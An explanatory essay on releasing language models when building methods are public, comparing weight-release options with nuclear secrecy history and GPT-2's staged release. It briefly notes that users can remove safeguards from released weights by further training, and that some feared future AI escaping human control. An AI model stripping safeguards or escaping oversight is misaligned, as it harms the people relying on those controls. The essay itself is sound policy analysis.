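# Releasing large language models to researchers when the know-how is already public

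## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Such models can now also write code and carry out tasks. A model's developer has to decide who may use it and on what terms. Since 2019, when OpenAI published its model GPT-2 in steps over nine months, developers have argued over whether to publish a new model, hold it back, or give it first to researchers and other vetted users. They disagree most strongly when the methods for building the model are already public.

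One side holds that secrecy is useless once the know-how is public, and that outsiders need the models to prepare for stronger ones. The other side answers that a finished model is more than the knowledge of how to build one, and that restricting access for even a few months can be worthwhile. Much of the disagreement is about what a developer keeps when it publishes a paper and what it loses when it hands over a model.

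### What it takes to make a language model

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

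To get that far, a developer needs a method, data, computing power and skilled engineers, and must then complete the training run successfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular uses, takes less computing power but a great deal of human labour.

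Developers rarely disclose everything involved in building a model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, does so for a family of six models, documenting them together with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and the logs of 58 training runs. The largest model was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its final weights take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model requires a server with several specialised chips.

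Engineering skill is harder to list. The K2 Team, for example, had to decide how much text to process between adjustments of the weights. It first planned on 67 million tokens, close to the figure that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used for a model with a similar amount of training text. In trials on three small models, halving that amount cut the prediction error on the training text by 2.7% to 5.1%. On separate text, the improvement was about 1% at best, and one model did very slightly worse. The team still halved the figure for its largest model. Training runs also go wrong partway through, so the team saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps and built a monitor that restarts a run, or returns it to an earlier copy, when the error changes in an unusual way.

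Some of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and from colleagues, and which written descriptions do not fully convey. In the debate over release, "know-how" covers the published methods and this practical skill, but not the finished model.

### What a published paper gives away

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, gave more detail than later became usual. It explained the method, charted the computing power used in training, and listed the sources of the training text with their sizes and proportions. For example, 410 billion tokens of filtered web pages made up 60% of the mix. A competent reader could learn what to build and roughly what the work would cost, but the paper did not come with the filtered text, the training code or the weights.

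Three years later, OpenAI withheld nearly all of this for GPT-3's successor. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety.

Even developers who let anyone download their models' weights often withhold much of the other information about how the models were made. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 releases with downloadable weights against 24 yes-or-no criteria for disclosure about pre-training. All 41 met the criterion for describing the stages of development, and 37 met the one for the amount of data. Only three gave a sufficient breakdown of the data by subject, and only two gave a sufficient account of the computing power used for the final run. None of the 27 releases that offered weights and little else included training code.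 DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. However, the total scores are a poor measure of disclosure about method, because 15 of the 24 criteria concern data and only three concern methods. A report can explain a model's design in detail and still score badly.

Company-wide figures show the same pattern. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and to what effect. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers rewrote most of the criteria in between and made some stricter. Some disclosures clearly stopped, though. The developer AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

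### The range of release choices

Publishing know-how and releasing a model are separate decisions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes access to the model itself from the components that help others replicate it, such as training code, settings and a technical paper. OpenAI published GPT-3's methods without its weights, and many developers have since released weights without publishing their methods. The options for releasing the model itself, from most closed to most open, are as follows.

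| Release choice | What the developer can monitor | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | All use | Everything | Everything |
| Controlled service | Requests and answers, account by account | The model, its safeguards and usage limits | Any account, or the whole service |
| Service for vetted users | The same, with knowledge of who the user is | The same, and the level of access each user has | The same |
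| Weights for named researchers | Who asked for a copy and who received one | Later versions | Permission for future downloads, but no copy already made |
| Weights for everyone | Very little | Later versions, which users may ignore | The official download page, but no copy already made |

With internal use, the developer keeps every control, but nobody outside can study the model. With a controlled service, people send requests over the internet to a model that runs on computers the developer controls. Toby Shevlane introduced the term "structured access" for this arrangement. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as allowing the developer to enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can also add safeguards, which are measures that make the model refuse dangerous uses or make the service block them, and can tighten them when someone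 finds a way round.

Even if a developer offers a model only as a service, a rival can train its own weaker model on the answers. This is called distillation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can speed the spread of advanced capabilities from closed models too.

Trusted access is structured access with fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), for instance, opened the model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to secure important software. Under trusted access, the developer keeps the weights and can still monitor use and close accounts. Vetting matters more, though, because approved users face fewer restrictions.

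A developer that sends weights only to named researchers relies largely on their promises, because it cannot see what they do with the files. It can still refuse new applicants. Solaiman calls this kind of gate on access unreliable as a technical mechanism, since researchers share within their own circles and a recipient can pass the weights on, but she adds that it is still a barrier to sharing. Some gates are not meant to keep the weights secret. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a download page that records each user's agreement to a use policy and lets the developers send them updates.

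An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the release of the weights as the critical boundary. After release, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but determined users keep the copies they already have. Users can also remove the safeguards with further training. If the developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only the people who choose to install the new version.

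Developers can move along this range over time. In a staged release, they publish a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watch for harm between steps. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close it again afterward.

The choice also determines what outsiders can learn. They can test how a model answers through a service. Some interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside, needs the weights, because a service normally returns only the model's answers. Repeating the training from the beginning requires the data and the code, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that the weights alone are not enough.

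### Two meanings of "transition period"

Both sides appeal to a limited stretch of time in which something useful has to happen, but they have different stretches in mind.

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to build and publish a model like GPT-3, gave its reasons in the 2021 essay *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The essay argues that the valuable time for safety research is before models become truly dangerous. Models of GPT-3's size had caused no catastrophe, so researchers could examine them safely and learn things that would matter for their successors. Although it does not use the phrase, the essay describes a "transition period" that ends when dangerous models arrive. On this view, a developer that withholds a harmless model wastes part of the time available for safety research.

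Five years later, the same idea of borrowed time supported the opposite policy. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model could find vulnerabilities (flaws in software) and write exploits (working methods of using those flaws to attack). They expected such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but feared that attackers might gain during a "transitional period". Anthropic therefore gave the model to a limited group first, so that defenders could begin repairs before similar models became widely available. A transition period starts when a capability first appears and lasts until society has adapted to its wide availability. A developer that withholds the model gives defenders more of that time.

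The dangers also differ, since EleutherAI was thinking mainly of future AI systems that might escape human control, while Carlini and colleagues were thinking of people who attack computers. A model can therefore be safe to study with respect to one danger and already a problem with respect to the other. EleutherAI's policy ruled out releasing a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of.

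### The argument for release, in premises

Reduced to its steps, the argument for releasing a model whose know-how is public runs as follows.

1. The methods for building the model are public.
2. Capable actors can therefore rebuild it soon.
3. Withholding the model therefore stops few of the worst actors.
4. Researchers need access to the model, both to study it and to prepare for stronger ones.
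5. Releasing the model is therefore responsible.

The argument that withholding a model stops few of the worst actors, because capable actors can rebuild it, works only if the worst actors have the money and engineers to do so or can get someone else's copy. Withholding does stop people who mean harm but have neither option. The argument depends on such people being a small part of the danger.

The argument also relies on three premises that its proponents often leave unstated. One is that delay is of little use to anyone. The word "soon" implies that withholding gains some time. The length of that delay depends partly on the capability lag, the time between the first model to reach a given ability and the first open-weight model to match it. Whether the delay is useful depends on whether defenders have work they can finish before the lag runs out.

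The argument also assumes that the finished model adds little to the know-how. But someone who has read a paper on the methods still has to find the data, chips and engineers, while someone with the weights needs only a machine large enough to run them. In risk assessment, this is a question of marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The estimate depends heavily on which existing tools are used for comparison. The added risk looks small if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, and larger if there is only a paper describing one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, even if each release looks acceptable.

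The remaining premise is that a model released to researchers stays with them. The need for study supports giving the model to people who will study it, not to everyone. A developer that limits the release to researchers because it objects to a wider one relies on every recipient to keep the weights private. If withholding the model stops few of the worst actors, a leak does little harm and the premise hardly matters. The premise matters more to a developer that doubts withholding stops so few but still wants to help researchers.

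## Nuclear secrecy and the control of material (1939–1979)

The dispute over publishing dangerous know-how goes back at least to the eve of the Second World War. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons, particles from the atomic nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus in two. This process, fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each fission also released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, perhaps an explosive one. At the start of 1939 nobody knew whether fission released that many neutrons.

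### Szilard's plan and the French refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues were unenthusiastic. He tried again in New York when he heard about fission. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he sent word to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that the work should stay secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, about 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, a Columbia colleague, answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

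The other group likely to look for the neutrons was in Paris, under Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who still signed himself Joliot. Szilard's first approach in their letters and cables, dated 2 February 1939, was tentative. He called his letter a precaution and promised to cable if the American physicists decided to restrict publication. The historian Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, found that Fermi also wrote to Paris the same week and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March it reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

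Szilard's and Fermi's teams had just found that fission releases neutrons and had asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Once Joliot-Curie's team published the same finding, Fermi saw no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, on which a chain reaction depends. He also thought Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans stayed silent, since they could read his results but he could not read theirs.

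On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing, and the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, as did a rival group in Washington. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the plan could work but went along with it.

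The French refused within days. Their cable described the proposal as very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's work. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the American bomb project, gave much the same explanation. Weart, who had the French group's papers and recollections, found further reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A bomb seemed many years off, since everyone still thought it would take tons of natural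 uranium. In a letter later that April, Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would be effective only if it included every laboratory able to work on the question.

At Columbia, the decision to publish rested partly on a mistake. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew about the neutron results and concluded that the secret was out, but it was Szilard who had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

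On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and two separate groups of scientists in Germany wrote to government ministries. Official research began in both countries, and the paper may have prompted Soviet physicists to act as well.

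### Voluntary censorship in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own paper, which concluded that a nuclear reactor could probably work. When a government committee on uranium met in April, its only suggestion to him was that the scientists might censor themselves.

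Szilard's most valuable success came that spring. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that it absorbs very few, so graphite, a cheap form of carbon, would work. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the head of the department, then took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned from carbon to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a research institute's summary of the episode, concludes more cautiously that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project,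 but that it fell far behind for several unrelated reasons and the delay may not have mattered much.

The informal system also sometimes failed. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection to fission, published their observation of the first step in that process.

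Protests from as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a formal arrangement. On his own initiative, Breit wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest to a small number of researchers. He planned to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates, so that their authors would keep the credit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government order. The physicists who had rejected Szilard's plan in 1939 accepted Breit's as German troops were overrunning France.

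### What the Smyth Report disclosed

The basic science was public before the American bomb project got under way in 1940. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth later listed what scientists everywhere had known by then, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962). They knew that neutrons split uranium and that a chain reaction might be explosive. They knew that uranium-235, a rare form (isotope) of the metal, splits more readily than the common uranium-238, and they understood the principles behind every method the project later used to separate the two. They did not know whether all this would produce a usable weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it would, which Smyth called "the great disclosure".

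Smyth's account of the project came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Scientists wanted it published so that citizens would understand the weapon, and Smyth said in his preface that he had written it for engineers and scientists who could explain it to everyone else. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had the opposite motive: he wanted to mark the limit of what its thousands of former workers could say. In a foreword, he threatened anyone who disclosed more with severe penalties under the Espionage Act, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI.

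The Smyth Report was stronger on physics than on engineering. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses Smyth's letters to trace what the censors cut. They kept basic nuclear physics but removed work on the weapon itself, including all mention of implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives. Groves also wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, arguing that an average scientist could not do such work without materials he could not get. Smyth himself left out nearly all the numerical constants.

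Groves reasoned that people could piece together the general picture from newspapers, and that the details were the real secrets. Critics at the time thought the general picture mattered more, because a rival would find the details as the work went on but could save a great deal of effort by knowing which methods had succeeded.

Soviet officials read the book closely. The first edition mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons, had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Somebody removed that sentence from the next edition. The Russian translators worked mainly from the later edition, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that their translation included the deleted sentence. The translators had compared the two editions, and the deletion may have drawn their attention to the point.

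### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

If rivals could learn the science, the United States needed another way to keep atomic weapons from spreading. In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, head of a public power authority, chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, its best-known scientist, and three industrial executives. After about seven weeks' work, they presented their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

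Oppenheimer and his colleagues began from the view that secrecy offered no adequate defence, since competent scientists throughout the world already knew the principal findings. But they distinguished purely theoretical knowledge from "the intimate practical details of know-how". Both gave the United States a lead, though they expected the American monopoly to disappear whatever anyone did, and thought an international agreement would only make this happen sooner.

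Uranium was easier to control. It is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both form only under special geological conditions, so an authority would have a limited number of places to watch. Turning ore into a weapon also takes large plants to separate uranium-235 or to make plutonium in reactors.

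The consultants started from the idea of a treaty banning atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors, but unanimously rejected it. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's owner intended. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and able scientists would not want a career in policing. Above all, each country would suspect the others of cheating and feel pressure to cheat first.

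The Acheson–Lilienthal Report (1946) proposed transferring the dangerous work from national governments to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or lease the uranium mines and run the refineries, the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under supervision, operate some power reactors with fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. This would make inspection much simpler. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign, and inspectors would not need to prove what its owner meant to do with the ore.

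The plan required rival governments to hand over their most valuable plants, and it never took effect. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, adding punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested atomic bombs. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, kept the consultants' focus on material but dropped international ownership. Countries still owned their mines, reactors and separation plants, and inspectors checked how they used them, which was close to the system that Barnard and colleagues had thought unworkable.

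The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promised not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any non-nuclear state to make them. The other members promised not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body.

In return, non-nuclear states kept the right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members also agreed to share equipment, materials and scientific information for such uses as fully as possible, and to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarmament. Inspectors can check whether a country has kept its promise about material, but the promise about disarmament has no deadline, and non-nuclear members have complained about this ever since.

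A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras to detect movements of material between visits. The agency aims to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", which it sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The inspections don't cover what a country's physicists know, and the members promised to spread much of that knowledge.

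India, which never joined, showed the risk in this approach in 1974, when it exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by agreeing on common restrictions on the sale of nuclear materials and equipment.

### Could newcomers design a bomb?

While diplomats worked on the treaty, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, tested how much protection design secrecy still gave. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) describes how the laboratory hired three physicists, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, who had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about nuclear physics. From May 1964 to April 1967, they tried to design a bomb using only unclassified sources. Pipkorn left early and Selden replaced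 him, so two people did most of the work, which came to about three person-years.

They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives must compress the core evenly from all sides, over the simpler gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been.

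*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes the project, and the government later released a heavily censored version. In its introduction to the documents, the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, gives the conclusion that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. The experiment showed less than that, because the physicists produced only a credible design and never had to obtain plutonium, machine it, make the explosive charges or test the finished bomb. Specialists also gave them accurate answers to questions about experiments, which a real newcomer would have to settle by trial and error. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) gives a partial list of what a country needs besides the will to build a bomb: physicists, but also plutonium or enriched uranium, chemists,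 processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, organisations able to manage large construction projects and somewhere to hold a test.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, questioned whether documents are enough even for the design. Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and on designers' recollections, they concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to the work. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would lose part of the knowledge needed to make the weapons. A later government would then have to reinvent them to some extent rather than simply copy them.

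Their evidence includes the original bomb project, whose physicists, they recalled in The Independent, had expected producing the plutonium and uranium to be the hard part. Eugene Wigner advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the task would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

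Later programmes also suggest that practical experience mattered. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but it still took more than five years to get from its decision to build a bomb in January 1947 to its first test in October 1952. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until August 1949. These delays are weak evidence for the effect of tacit knowledge alone, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A lack of practical experience may have slowed them, but both still built bombs.

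### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. This weapon uses an atomic bomb to set off a much larger explosion. Morland said he had relied on unclassified sources. According to EBSCO's reference article on the case, the experts agreed that his account was accurate, but government witnesses said it could help others build the bomb, while defence witnesses said scientists already knew what was in it.

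Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and then issued a preliminary injunction. According to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, he said that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe freedom of the press, while one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base and skilled scientists. He favoured secrecy because the article might still help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends.

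The injunction held for about six months. During the case, people found official reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then, on 16 September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day because it no longer had a secret to protect. *The Progressive* published the article in November, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* records. No higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right to block publication.

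### How much time secrecy bought

Officials had tried to estimate the value of such delays as early as 1946. Some secret information had to be disclosed before the United Nations could discuss the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Acheson and his committee judged, in the covering letter to the report by Barnard and colleagues, that the disclosure might save as much as a year for a country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb within five years. They thought a country on a much slower schedule would gain nothing appreciable.

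Smyth reached a similar figure in 1962, when he reconsidered his own report. He thought continued secrecy might have delayed other countries by a few months, or even a year or two, but he did not consider this very important. He pointed out that the United States had never released official information on the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had quickly built one anyway. Smyth was defending the report's publication, which President Truman had approved, and a year matters more in wartime than it did to him in 1962. But he also noted that any country, whatever it had read, faced an enormous engineering and industrial effort.

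The carbon measurement of 1940 is the best case for secrecy, because keeping it secret left Germany short of a material. Germany had graphite, but its physicists did not know that graphite would work, so they spent the war trying to get enough deuterium.

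## GPT-2 and the first staged release (2019)

In February 2019 OpenAI described how its language model GPT-2 worked but withheld the full model, much as the Smyth Report had explained the physics of the atomic bomb but left out the engineering.

### What OpenAI withheld, and why

Little in GPT-2's design was new. It was a larger version of an earlier OpenAI model. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on text from 8 million web pages, collected by following links posted on Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users.

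OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) and released a technical paper, the smallest of the model's four versions, and the code for generating text with it. That version had 124 million parameters, about 8% as many as the largest. OpenAI withheld the training text, the training code and the weights of the three larger versions.

OpenAI's main worry was that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake text in bulk. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, so a user could throw away the failures. People could also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of texts. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, it could write reviews to match a chosen star rating. OpenAI listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media,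 and spam.

OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish it. It expected the staged release to limit how many groups did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted a staged release in May, when it published the version with 355 million parameters. Before doing so, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, what uses it could observe, and how soon others were likely to publish something similar. It concluded that many groups could already train an equally capable model.

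OpenAI also began sharing the two larger versions with selected partners. In August it announced that four institutions were studying the full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined whether detectors could still recognise text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

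Researchers outside these partnerships could still study samples of GPT-2's output. In May OpenAI published about 250,000 samples for each version of the model and each sampling method, including the versions it was still withholding, so that anyone could work on detecting generated text or on bias.

The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change that plan. Neither did, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version came out in November. Other developers had by then released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

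### What the checks between releases found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell showed people news articles written with GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propaganda team might, so the result reflects the model working with a human editor.

Cornell also had readers rate the credibility of text from three versions. Out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the full model. But the increase looked small partly because the 774-million version was already public. The full model scored 0.84 points above the 355-million version, which was released in May. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can approve a large total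 change through a series of small ones.

The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that it could produce propaganda for each. Detectors were not very accurate on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the full model's text. The company had estimated in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The difference matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it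 would wrongly flag only about ten.

OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It also found useful applications, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) mentions code completion, help with grammar and question-answering for medical assistance. But the lack of known misuse is weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not see what people did with a downloaded copy and its detectors could not reliably recognise GPT-2's output. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

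### Two student copies

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. None of them had published a model the size of the full GPT-2. Two attempts by students to replicate GPT-2 give a better idea of how much the published paper had revealed.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in June that he had built a copy with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. He had never worked with this kind of model. Google gave him free use of a machine that he considered more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained the model on it for about a week.

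Leahy had to guess at details that the paper left out, such as how OpenAI had varied the learning rate during training and how it had joined separate texts together. He collected his own web pages, and he used a different optimizer because OpenAI's needed more memory than he had.

The copy turned out to be poor. On LAMBADA, a standard test of how well a model predicts a word that depends on a long passage before it, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47 (lower is better). Leahy reported his model's score in *Addendum* after OpenAI helped him measure it. He thought his model wrote worse than even the smallest GPT-2. So the paper and equal hardware had not been enough to match GPT-2, although he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

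Before he knew this, Leahy had planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI employees did not change his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of MIRI did. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers needed to be used to delaying releases and to respecting colleagues who did, even if the worry later proved mistaken. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Leahy's explanation at length. Some commenters there called his decision not to publish symbolic, since such a weak copy could do little harm, and Leahy agreed. Later, at EleutherAI, he made the case for release.

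Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, published a full-sized copy of GPT-2 before the end of August. Google provided the computing, which they and their colleagues valued at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. Their copy had similar perplexity to OpenAI's model on most of the texts they tried. They did not know exactly how OpenAI had filtered its training text, and their attempts to ask had failed.

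Unlike Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen could start from the published code for Grover, a similar model built by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They adapted the code and kept most of its settings, so they had a working version of what OpenAI was withholding. Two cases are too few to measure how much such code helps, and the students' skill may also have differed. But the paper alone had not been enough to reproduce GPT-2. That also took another team's code and donated computing power, and all three were available within about six months.

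### The dispute over withholding

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning group fast.ai, estimated that making a copy of GPT-2 would take a month of rented computing costing about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error (*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, 2019). He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months, and he welcomed the time to prepare. But he thought the most serious threat was a foreign government interfering in an election. A cost of $100,000 would stop small organisations, including some that might help with the defence, but not a government.

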